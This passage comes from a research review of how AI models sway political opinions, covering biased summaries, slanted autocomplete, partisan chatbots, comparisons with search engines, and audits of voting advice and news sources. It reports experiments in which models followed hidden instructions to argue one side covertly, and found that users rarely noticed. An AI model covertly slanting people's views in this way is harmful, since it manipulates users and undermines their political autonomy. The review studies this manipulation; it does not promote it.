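GPT-4o wrote three of the versions, so the experiment can also be used to compare latent bias with prompted bias. Measured against Wikipedia, the default summaries, which answered a neutral question, had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. Their effect was about as large as that of the deliberately conservative ones, but in the opposite direction.

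The liberal summaries appear more powerful than the conservative ones in this comparison only because the baseline is Wikipedia. A company that adds an instruction to GPT-4o starts from the model's default. Relative to that default, the liberal instruction moved the average opinion by 0.10 points and the conservative instruction moved it by 0.21. The conservative instruction had the larger effect partly because it first offset the default lean.

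The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts (0.21, 0.18 and 0.19 points), while the conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives, who moved by 0.17 points. Readers were not simply rejecting whatever conflicted with their politics, since the liberal summaries moved conservatives too. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instruction may have conflicted with the model's own leanings and produced less effective text. The choice of events may also have contributed, because it is probably easier to write a sympathetic account of strikers and student protesters than a critical one that persuades their supporters.

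### Writing with a biased assistant

The experiments on writing began with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 Americans replied to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, when they paused typing, and could accept them word by word. A hidden instruction told the model to argue that social media was good for society for one group and bad for the other. The researchers called the resulting influence "latent persuasion", but the slant came from their instruction to the model.

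Participants were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the side their assistant favoured. Convenience explains some of this effect, because people who finished quickly were influenced most. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and posts by those who spent four to six minutes on the task still leaned toward the assistant's side.

Participants' opinions changed less than their writing did. In a later survey, 45% of those who had used the assistant that praised social media agreed that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). The effect on their writing was more than twice as large, at about d = 0.5, so evidently many participants wrote things that did not change their minds.

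Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues followed this up with two experiments on more political subjects, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided, and another received GPT-3.5 suggestions of about 24 words that favoured such tests. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing and received no suggestions as they wrote.

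The people who wrote with suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group, on a scale from 1 to 5. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list. This is some evidence that influence during writing involves more than learning new arguments, but the list also appeared only once, at the start, while the suggestions appeared repeatedly and continued the person's own sentences.

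The second experiment measured change better because the researchers asked its 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks in advance. The participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Participants who saw the suggestions moved from their earlier positions toward the AI's side, while the control group did not move. Jakesch and colleagues asked people about their earlier beliefs only after the task, and the assistant had slightly shifted even those recollections.

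The half-point difference from writing suggestions can't be fairly compared with the tenth of a point that separated readers of GPT-4o's default summaries from Wikipedia readers. The suggestions argued openly for one answer to the question participants later faced, while the summaries described a strike or a protest and the questions concerned broader issues. No experiment has given the same slanted material to some people as a summary and to others as writing suggestions.

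The researchers also found a shift among people who accepted none of the suggested words, about 30% of users in the first experiment. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that mere exposure may be enough to cause it. This inference is weaker than the main result because people chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who refused them all may have differed from the control group before they started writing.

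### Noticing the slant and being warned about it

Few participants recognised the bias. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of the people whose assistant agreed with them noticed that it was unbalanced. Even among those whose assistant disagreed with them, only 30% noticed.

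Williams-Ceci's team warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes co-author Mor Naaman as saying that "nothing helped".

In the search experiments by Epstein and colleagues, warnings reduced the effect of biased rankings by roughly half or more. One possible reason for the difference is that a searcher who distrusts the ranking can scroll down and open other pages, while a writer who distrusts a suggestion has already read it and can only ignore it. Williams-Ceci's team wonders whether a warning has to appear beside each biased suggestion to have any effect.

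### How writing differs from reading

Someone who reads a one-sided summary draws a conclusion from a selection of facts. If the conclusion is wrong, adding the missing facts might correct it. Someone who writes a one-sided argument also supplies some of the material. They may search their memory for examples that support the sentence on the screen, and those examples are true and their own.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then showed them a replay of the session and asked what they had been thinking. Many had stopped working out their own ideas when a suggestion appeared and had only asked themselves whether they agreed with it. One man accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people, then felt he should explain why he had said it and added his own experience. Another participant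 had planned to write mostly about the benefits but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Most still felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, though they could not choose which ideas the assistant offered.

Psychologists knew long before AI assistants that writing an argument can change the writer's attitude, but they disagree about why. The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance: people feel discomfort after arguing for something they don't believe, and relieve it by changing their belief. People who freely chose to write the argument should feel more discomfort, and so change their attitudes more. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers et al., 2024) tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Those who wrote an essay against their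 own views did report different attitudes from those who wrote a neutral essay, but stressing that they were free to refuse made no significant difference.

The result supports the idea that writing itself matters, but counts against the standard dissonance explanation. Williams-Ceci mentions two other possible explanations, which her experiments were not designed to distinguish. People may infer their beliefs from what they have just written, or writing may bring one side's considerations to mind more easily. The second would resemble an emphasis effect, although in the Klan rally experiments news frames changed how important a consideration seemed, not how readily people thought of it.

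### Whether slanted suggestions take a stance

Most of the suggestions in these experiments took a stance. In an example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued with a claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it is unconstitutional. In the 2023 experiment, judges found that 86% of GPT-3's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. Anyone who read these suggestions together would see the bias at once. Bias in the default history summaries would be much harder to notice, because they didn't recommend anything.

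Users don't notice that the stance is the assistant's, because the assistant never writes "I think" and instead suggests sentences in the user's voice. This makes the influence covert, but the attitude shifts in the writing experiments are still mainly evidence about advocacy, which is different from selective emphasis. They can't be used to estimate the effect of an assistant that suggested only accurate, neutral sentences, all about one side's favourite issues.

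Bhat and colleagues analysed which topics appeared in the suggestions and final text of 1,291 of the writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. With the critical assistant, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of suggestions and 14.5% of the final text. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic made people's odds of writing about it roughly four times as high. Even when the researchers counted only words that participants typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. Some participants who disagreed with a suggestion wrote a rebuttal, so their posts were still about the assistant's topic.

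Part of this correlation probably reflects participants' own choice of topics rather than agenda-setting, because the model continued whatever they had already written. Someone who began with addiction would have received more suggestions about addiction. The comparison between the randomly assigned assistants is more reliable. People who used the critical assistant wrote more about harms, and those who used the favourable one wrote more about benefits. In both cases the choice of topic came with an opinion about it, and the researchers did not measure whether participants came to see the suggested topics as more important.

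Ordinary writing help from AI can also change how readers perceive a political opinion, even when nobody instructs the AI to favour a side. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions and then edited AI versions until these reflected their views. They left 77% of the AI versions unchanged. Readers who didn't know that AI was involved judged the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. The effect exaggerates opinions on both sides rather than favouring one party.

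The exaggeration may also affect other people. In an experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points further than the same writers' unaided ones. The gap was 2.87 points where the AI had most changed readers' impression of the writer, and disappeared where that impression had changed least. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion itself persuades. But they also found that the AI changed weak writing more than strong writing, so the gap may be larger partly because the original paragraphs were weaker.

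Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the distortion. Generating several versions and automatically choosing the one closest to the writer's position cut the added extremity by about 55%, but writers then preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

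## Experiments in which people talk with a chatbot

A conversation gives an assistant more chances to influence someone than a summary does. The user asks follow-up questions and raises objections, and each reply can return to the same few considerations. Conversations are also harder to study than news stories with fixed wording, because a language model writes a different text for each participant and researchers control it only through instructions. In most of these experiments the instructions told the chatbot to take a side, so the results combine the effects of framing and advocacy.

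### An attempt to test framing alone

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether framing alone can change people's minds. In 2024 they asked 336 Americans to rate their preferred level of defence spending from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase), discuss the subject with one of three chatbots, and rate it again. One bot was neutral and asked balanced questions. The other two appealed to fiscal responsibility, one to argue for a smaller military budget and the other for a larger one. According to the researchers, all three gave the same accurate facts.

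| Chatbot | Participants | Average change | Difference from neutral | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller budget | 99 | −0.44 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| Neutral | 123 | −0.25 | | |
| Larger budget | 116 | +0.18 | +0.43 | 0.39 |

(The paper's group sizes add up to 338 rather than 336.) Only the bot that favoured a larger budget had a significantly different effect from the neutral one. The difference between the smaller-budget bot and the neutral bot could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), although the paper's summary reports an effect for both bots that took a side. People who talked with the neutral bot also lowered their preferred spending by a quarter of a point, perhaps because any balanced discussion of a budget brings up other uses for the money. More than half of the drop in the smaller-budget group would therefore probably have happened without any persuasion.

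These shifts can't be attributed to framing, because both bots also argued for a side. The first bot's instructions included "Persuasively convince the user to decrease the military budget", and the second bot's had the same sentence with "increase". Both sets of instructions told the bot to appeal to fiscal conservatism without naming it. The two bots therefore appealed to the same value but argued for opposite positions, which is nearly the reverse of a framing experiment.

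The chatbots probably gave different facts too. Their instructions didn't list facts to use, and Wise and colleagues report that some liberals who raised their preferred spending had learned new information from the bot, such as the military's role in technological innovation. Still, this experiment comes closer than the others to testing framing alone.

The researchers recruited 514 people and lost 178 of them (35%) to connection errors, unfinished surveys and conversations of fewer than six messages. If people who disliked a bot's argument were more likely to give up, those who remained would be unusually easy to persuade. The paper does not report how many people each chatbot lost. The differences in size between the final groups are small enough to be due to chance, but the groups could still have lost different kinds of people.

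Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people move away from the side a bot argues for. Of the 35 conservatives who talked with the smaller-budget bot, 12 raised their preferred spending, but so did 9 of the 35 who talked with the neutral bot. The evidence for backfire among conservatives is therefore a difference of three people. Among liberals, 7 of the 62 who talked with the larger-budget bot lowered their rating (11%), compared with 9 of the 68 who talked with the neutral bot (13%). The paper counts another 32 liberals as cases of backfire, but their ratings did not change. Many of them argued fiercely with the bot, which shows that they resisted it but not that they moved away from its side.

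### Chatbots with a hidden party line

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk with versions of GPT-3.5 that had hidden instructions to respond as a neutral citizen, a "radical left US Democrat" or a "radical right US Republican". The researchers also instructed the partisan bots to avoid words such as "liberal" and "Republican", so that participants would not guess the study's purpose.

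In one task, participants played a mayor who had to divide spare money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the bot and then revised it. Democrats who talked with the conservative bot moved about 8.4 percentage points of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who talked with the liberal bot moved about the same amount in the opposite direction. Most of the differences from the neutral group were statistically significant.

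The researchers then had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques and frames in each conversation. All three bots relied mostly on the same techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, and the differences between them were not quite statistically significant. Their frames, however, clearly differed. The conservative bot differed most from the neutral one in its use of the policy evaluation, security, and health and safety frames, and the liberal bot in its use of the fairness and economics frames.

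Fisher and colleagues conclude that the bots' bias took the form of different framing, not different techniques. This reasonably describes what the bots wrote, but it doesn't show that the frames changed anyone's budget. The researchers had instructed the conservative bot to favor more money for public safety and veterans, and it is hard to recommend spending on police without mentioning safety. Also, 48% of participants asked the bot for its opinion on the budget, so many may simply have taken its advice.

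The other task was more like an ordinary request for information. Participants asked the bot about obscure subjects, and 81% of their opening messages were some version of "What is this?" The conservative bot reduced both parties' support for multifamily housing and the Lacey Act, a 1900 law against wildlife trafficking. The liberal bot did not raise support above the neutral group's level, because the neutral bot had already increased support in both parties. Most people who learn of a law against wildlife trafficking for the first time will probably approve of it. A chatbot can therefore change opinions just by describing a subject, so talking to a neutral bot is not the same baseline as having no conversation.

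About 54% of those who talked with a partisan bot recognised its bias. The bots seemed to influence them about as much as they influenced everyone else, but this is weak evidence that noticing bias offers no protection. The researchers could not randomly assign people to notice, and they acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect a difference. The most slanted conversations were probably also the easiest to recognise as biased, which could hide a protective effect.

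In another experiment from 2024, reported in *Hidden Persuaders*, Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered US voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with GPT-4, Claude 3 or Llama 3. Nobody told the models to favour a candidate, yet Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The result was an early sign that default answers might affect votes. But the study compares the same voters before and after a conversation, so it can't separate the effect of slant from that of spending several minutes thinking about the candidates. Developers have since replaced all three models, and the study is now mainly of historical interest.

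### The same models with and without instructions

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested default answers directly in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, comparing models that behaved normally with models instructed to persuade on policy proposals about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. The first version of their paper reported that voters who discussed an issue with a chatbot were up to 5 percentage points more likely to express the chatbot's preferences, even when they were only looking for information. The researchers have since run a larger preregistered experiment with 1,523 new participants, which produced different results.

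Each participant chose "support" or "oppose" for one proposal on each of the four topics. For some proposals, they first had a three-minute conversation with a model. For each topic, the researchers picked the most liberal and most conservative models they could find, judging by the models' answers to survey questions. In the unsteered condition, which tests latent bias, they told the model only to stay on topic and behave naturally. In the steered condition, which tests prompted bias, they told it to argue for one side.

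| Comparison | Shift toward the model's side | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All models together | +3.5 points | 1.48 (1.28 to 1.72) |
| Unsteered models | −0.2 points | 0.98 (0.82 to 1.17) |
| Steered compared with unsteered | +10.6 points | 3.36 (2.46 to 4.61) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. Unsteered models had no detectable influence, while models given a short instruction to argue for a side had a large one. The 3.5-point average combines both groups, so it does not measure the effect of ordinary chatbot use.

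The experiment was also large enough to make the null result informative. Converted to percentage points at the same rate as the other results, the interval for unsteered models runs from about −1.8 to +1.4. The researchers had decided in advance that the smallest meaningful effect would be about 4 points by the same conversion. They stopped recruiting early because more participants were very unlikely to change the result. An effect of one point remains possible, and could matter in a close referendum if it applied to millions of users.

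An important limitation is that Aldahoul and colleagues chose the models by the positions they took when told to pretend to be a voter, not by the slant of their answers in conversation. A model that opposes a tax cut when it has to pick a side may still give a balanced account to someone who asks about the proposal. In a separate part of the study, they put real ChatGPT users' political questions to five other models. LLM graders rated 64% to 81% of each model's replies as neutral, and ChatGPT's original replies also fell in that range. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models' default answers had little effect on these four topics, but it doesn't show how much effect a clearly slanted default answer would have.

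One-sided information does seem to affect people's attitudes when they know little about a subject. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a preregistered experiment from August, was about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see AI search results that were favourable or unfavourable to the system, written in a neutral or flattering tone. The slant of the information had a strong effect on participants' attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who had come across ranked-choice voting before.

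This experiment compared a version with favourable information to one with unfavourable information, so the difference between either version and a balanced answer is probably smaller than the effect it measured. The two versions presumably also contained different facts, so the result is not evidence about framing alone. The findings on trust are hard to interpret because people who already trusted AI were less susceptible to the slant, while people who believed that machines are generally objective were more susceptible, and one might expect those groups to overlap.

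### Chatbots compared with web search

Many people who ask a chatbot about politics would otherwise have used a search engine, so it matters whether a chatbot changes their beliefs differently than a search would. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and found no difference.

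Researchers asked 1,147 UK residents to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. About half, chosen at random, used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and the rest used an internet search engine. Before and after their research, participants rated how much they agreed with true and false factual statements, and with political opinions such as "Immigration is a good thing for Britain overall". The two topics each person did not research served as a comparison.

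Chatbot users and search users both came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by similar amounts. Both groups also moved in a progressive direction on the topics they had researched. This shift averaged 0.23 in the units of the researchers' statistical model, and the difference between the groups was only 0.02.

This null result deserves more weight than most because participants used popular assistants with their standard settings and asked their own questions. They spent an average of 18 minutes researching topics that British voters care about, much longer than a typical framing experiment allows. If these chatbots had shifted people's views toward one side much more than web pages do, the two groups' views should have differed visibly by the end.

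The study does not show, however, that chatbots and search engines have the same effect. The researchers decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and +0.05 as negligible. A test of equivalence normally requires the whole interval to fit inside that range, but the 95% interval for the difference in political beliefs runs from −0.12 to +0.16. At the top of the interval, chatbots would have moved people 0.16 further than search engines did, a large difference given that the average shift was 0.23.

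In a further study with 1,711 participants, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive with some people and sycophantic with others. The persuasive version had to argue for a randomly chosen side, using only logical arguments and accurate information. The researchers found no difference from the ordinary GPT-4o and concluded that even a chatbot told to persuade did not change people's views any further.

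That conclusion goes beyond the reported figure, which measures whether people became better at telling true statements from false ones. A chatbot could use accurate facts to persuade someone to support harsher prison sentences without changing this score. The chatbot's side was also chosen at random, so if it moved half its users to the left and half to the right, the two shifts would cancel out in any average that ignored which side it had argued for. The paper doesn't estimate whether people moved toward the side assigned to their chatbot, which would be the proper test. The main comparison between chatbots and search is much better evidence than this follow-up.

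### Possible explanations for the null result

The most obvious explanation is that chatbots and search engines lean the same way. Both groups became more progressive, and comparing two equally slanted sources will show no difference. Language models learn from much of the same web text that search engines index. Luettgau and colleagues also point out that most search engines now include AI features such as summaries, so some people in the search group may have read AI text too.

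A shared shift does not prove a shared slant, though, because learning more about these four topics might have moved people to the left whatever the source, just as a plain description of the Lacey Act made people support it. The experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues also counts against the idea that conversations with chatbots generally push people to the left. They compared unsteered models with a baseline of balanced conversations and no conversation, and found no shift to the left or right. But participants had only three minutes per topic and answered one question at the end, so the experiment might have missed a shift of the size seen in Britain.

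Another possible explanation is that the topics were too familiar. Most British adults had already heard a lot about immigration and Covid-19, while the experiments that found clear effects from one-sided information mostly used obscure subjects, such as the 1919 strike in the study by Shu and colleagues. Familiarity probably makes small differences in emphasis less effective, but participants' opinions still shifted in both groups. In the American experiment, steered models also changed people's opinions on taxes, gun control and immigration, which are also familiar topics.

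The outcome measures may explain more. For each topic, participants rated ten broad opinions, such as whether prison sentences should be harsher. A few were about priorities, such as whether climate change is the UK's most serious problem or whether economic growth matters more than reducing consumption. But the researchers combined these with the rest into a single comparison of progressive and conservative views, so a change in priorities alone would be hard to see. For example, a chatbot that focused on the cost of prisons might lead someone to think about crime mainly in terms of public spending without changing their view on sentencing, and the experiment could easily have missed that change of emphasis. The study therefore provides much less evidence about agenda-setting than about opinions.

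The task may also have limited the chatbots' influence. Participants were looking for facts, and a chatbot has fewer choices about what to include when it answers "How many people migrated to the UK last year?" than when it answers "What are the main arguments about immigration?"

The simplest reading of the evidence is that these assistants were not much more slanted than the web pages people would otherwise have found, at least on these topics. This fits the American experiment, which detected no effect from unsteered models. Chatbots and search engines could still share a slant, and there could be small effects that neither experiment could detect, but the evidence is inconsistent with the claim that ordinary chatbot use was causing large political shifts on these issues.

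### Chatbots that openly argue for a side

Chatbots can change people's political opinions when researchers instruct them to persuade. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters toward her by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by around 10 points.

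In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes chatbots persuasive, testing 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 UK adults. How researchers trained and instructed a model mattered more than its size or its ability to tailor arguments to the individual. Models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

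The chatbots in these experiments argued for a stance and could use whatever claims would help, including some that were false. Their arguments were aimed at people's beliefs and evaluations as well as the weight people gave each consideration. Because the experiments do not separate these parts, the results should not be read as framing effects. An answer that states no position, and differs from another only in what it puts first, uses only a small part of these methods of persuasion.

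If a chatbot that is free to use any argument moves the other side's voters by about 4 points in a US presidential race, a change of emphasis in a neutral answer will probably move them less. The 10.6-point gap between steered and unsteered models also suggests this, because those two conditions differed only in the instruction to argue. However, people may discount open persuasion more than a neutral-looking answer, so the effect of emphasis could be larger than these results suggest.

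### Warnings that a chatbot favours the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, measured how much people discount a chatbot they think is partisan. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 then tried to persuade each person of the economists' view over three rounds of conversation. The researchers told it to be as persuasive as possible but not to make up evidence.

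Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen and another read a general warning that AI systems may be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The fourth read the same warning and facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. All the information was true, but the researchers showed Democrats and Republicans different parts of it.

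Among people who saw no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points (23% less) among those who read that the training data favoured the other party, and by 0.86 points (28% less) among those who also read about Altman. Without a warning, 34.4% of people completely abandoned the belief, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger warning. The general warning made no detectable difference.

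People seem to need to know which way a source leans before they can discount it. This could help explain why warnings failed in the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and her colleagues, although writing with an assistant differs from arguing with one in other ways too. It also suggests that a standard notice saying "AI can be biased" will do little to protect users.

Users do not apply this discount to slant they do not notice. In a survey that Luettgau and colleagues ran just after the 2024 UK election, 62% of people who had used chatbots for political information considered them politically neutral. Those users would have no reason to read a slanted answer with the suspicion they might bring to a party leaflet. Suspicion alone would not make slant harmless either, since even the stronger warning left nearly three-quarters of the chatbot's effect in place.

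The warnings also did not help people judge the answers. The chatbot had the same instructions in every group, but people who read that it favoured the other party became more resistant to its arguments, which most economists would accept. A politician who calls an assistant biased could have the same effect on its users, whether or not the accusation is true.

In the transcripts, people who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, but they were not more likely to dismiss it out of hand. This suggests that they resisted by disputing its claims. Users cannot dispute an argument that the chatbot leaves out, so a warning may do less against selective emphasis than it did against open persuasion.

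## Studies of which issues, parties and sources assistants bring up

An answer can leave out whole issues, parties and news sources as well as individual arguments. Researchers have counted what assistants mention and compared the results with search engines, news coverage and opinion polls. They have much less evidence on whether these choices change what users think is important.

### Issues and parties in answers about elections

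Stefan Geiß's (2026) agenda-setting study of Norway's 2025 election campaign compared how much attention AI chatbots, search engines and news websites gave to each issue, candidate and party. When the questions were conventional, all three emphasised very similar issues and candidates. They differed mainly in their treatment of parties, with news media concentrating on the large ones and chatbots giving all the major parties roughly similar attention.

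Whether equal attention counts as slant depends on the baseline. A chatbot that gives parties equal attention makes a smaller party more visible than a newspaper does, and more visible than its share of the vote would suggest. The smaller party's supporters would call that fair, but the largest party might not.

When questions included personal information, such as the user's occupation or ideology, the chatbots' answers shifted to concentrate on issues and parties specific to the question. For example, a teacher who mentions her job might hear mostly about schools and the parties that campaign on them. Geiß warns that users and chatbots could together start a self-reinforcing spiral of partisan selectivity, though this is a prediction about what users might do next rather than a finding.

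Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, made a similar comparison for the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. In the week before each vote, they used automated browsers to enter neutral queries into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, and collected 4,358 first pages of results. They also put more conversational questions to Microsoft Copilot, which could search the web, and ChatGPT, which could not. One question was "What are the best European Parliament parties?" and another, close to a direct request for an agenda, was "What issues should I care the most about during American elections?"

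For Europe, the researchers counted mentions of politicians and parties and sorted them into political families. All four search engines and ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than any other family. The radical right's share of mentions on Google was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 above its share of the 2019 vote and 17 above its share of media coverage. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than polls and past results would predict, but not more than the media did. Both language models mentioned Green parties more than most of the baselines would predict.

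ChatGPT gave the radical right more attention than its share in the polls, but it was passing on an emphasis already present in the news. Geiß's results from Norway also suggest that chatbots mostly repeat the media's agenda when people ask ordinary questions. Someone who switched from news sites to a chatbot might therefore see much the same issues, including any that the media cover too much.

For the United States, Damião and colleagues classified issues by whether surveys showed that they mattered more to Republican or Democratic voters. Google was the most lopsided, with 83% of its results on issues that mattered more to Republicans. That figure fell to 62% without the economy, which the study counted as one of those issues although voters in both parties care about it. ChatGPT mentioned issues roughly in proportion to their importance to the public. In ChatGPT's and Copilot's answers,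 topics that matter mainly to Republicans appeared almost twice as often as those that matter mainly to Democrats, although the paper also describes Copilot as leaning slightly toward the Democratic ones.

The researchers conclude that the language models were more balanced than the search engines. But they had far fewer answers from the models, 205 by one count in the paper and 174 by another. These answers came from two models and covered two elections, and those about the European election were spread over five countries. The models also refused to answer some questions. With so little data, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate lean.

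The counts also don't measure tone, so an answer that warned readers about a radical-right party would count the same as one that praised it. Damião and colleagues reply that visibility affects votes whatever the tone, and cite earlier research on elections. That research concerned other media, and chatbot users may not respond the same way.

Most tests of political bias ask models for opinions, so they give different results. In the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026), Stephanie Brandl describes how her team gave several popular models a questionnaire from the 2022 Danish election. All of them came out at the centre or to the left of it. This is compatible with the European audit, because a model can give left-of-centre answers and still mention radical-right parties more often than their support in the polls would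 suggest.

### Voting advice in the Netherlands

In a country with many parties, a recommendation can also affect which parties a voter considers. The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested chatbots' voting advice and reported the results in *AP warns: chatbots give biased voting advice* (2025), shortly before the general election of 29 October 2025. It built fictitious voter profiles, each matching a particular party, from the policy statements in two established online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the regulator used 1,500 profiles and tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's model. The regulator asked each chatbot which three parties best suited the profile.

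The chatbots' first choice was either the hard-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) put the PVV's share at 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA's at 25%. The chatbots almost never put the Christian Democrats (CDA), the farmers' party BBB, the Calvinist SGP or DENK first, even when the profile exactly matched that party's views.

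The exact matches are the best evidence in the test, because a chatbot that assigns a CDA profile to another party is wrong by the test's own standard. Few audits of political answers have such a clear baseline. A high total for two parties alone would be unremarkable if most profiles resembled those parties' voters. The regulator's *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) describes a "vacuum cleaner effect", in which chatbots assigned most progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most conservative ones to the PVV, while centre parties hardly ever appeared.

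The regulator could not determine the cause, because the companies do not disclose enough about how the models work. The models may have identified which side a profile was on and then named the best-known party on that side. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA had come first and second in the 2023 election, so older training text would have mentioned both often. If so, the distortion came from the parties' prominence rather than a bias towards left or right, and a test that only measured the average lean might have missed it, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

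These results differ from Norway's, where chatbots spread their attention across the major parties, but the tasks also differed. The Dutch test had chatbots name three parties, so they had to leave most out, even though a chatbot describing an election can mention every party. It therefore shows what happens when someone asks for a recommendation and gets one. ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate in the Princeton team's audit before the US midterms, but the Dutch regulator found that companies' measures to stop chatbots from giving voting advice often failed.

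### Which news sources assistants choose

Audits of sources are narrower, because the researcher supplies the subject and records whose reporting the assistant uses. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) compared Google News with three models that could search the web. They told each model that it was assisting a news reader and should return the ten latest articles in English, with links. Each request was "Give me the latest online news about" followed by one of 24 topics, such as the Gaza war or US tariffs. They repeated this every day from 15 to 21 May 2025 and collected 504 answers.

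| System | Links returned | Different websites | Average number of websites per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 291 | 19.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 157 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,657 | 127 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 117 | 15.2 |

The clearest comparison is between GPT-4o mini and Google News, which returned almost the same number of links, though GPT-4o mini's came from fewer than half as many websites. Gemini's low total number of websites is harder to interpret because it returned only about half as many links. Its average per topic was not significantly different from Google's.

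Minici and colleagues compared three models with Google News, using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of news outlets, and found that the models leaned in different directions. GPT-4o mini gave more space than Google News to right-leaning and factually reliable outlets. Claude favoured institutions and civil-society groups and slightly increased the share of right-leaning sources, while Gemini leaned modestly left. The baseline, Google News, has its own selection policy.

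Fewer outlets don't necessarily mean a narrower range of views. Ten local newspapers may all publish the same agency report, and a single newspaper may print both sides of an argument. The researchers classified each outlet as a whole, so they could not tell whether individual articles were slanted. They also asked only for a list of links, whereas most people who ask an assistant about the news get a summary, in which one source may supply nearly all the content and another only a date.

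NewsGuard, an organisation that assesses the reliability of news sites, audited AI tools' answers to questions based on "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites that look like independent local news outlets. It chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, wrote questions based on their recent coverage of candidates and issues, and collected 168 answers from seven AI tools. Two NewsGuard analysts described the results in Politico magazine in September 2026, in an article that Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes at length.

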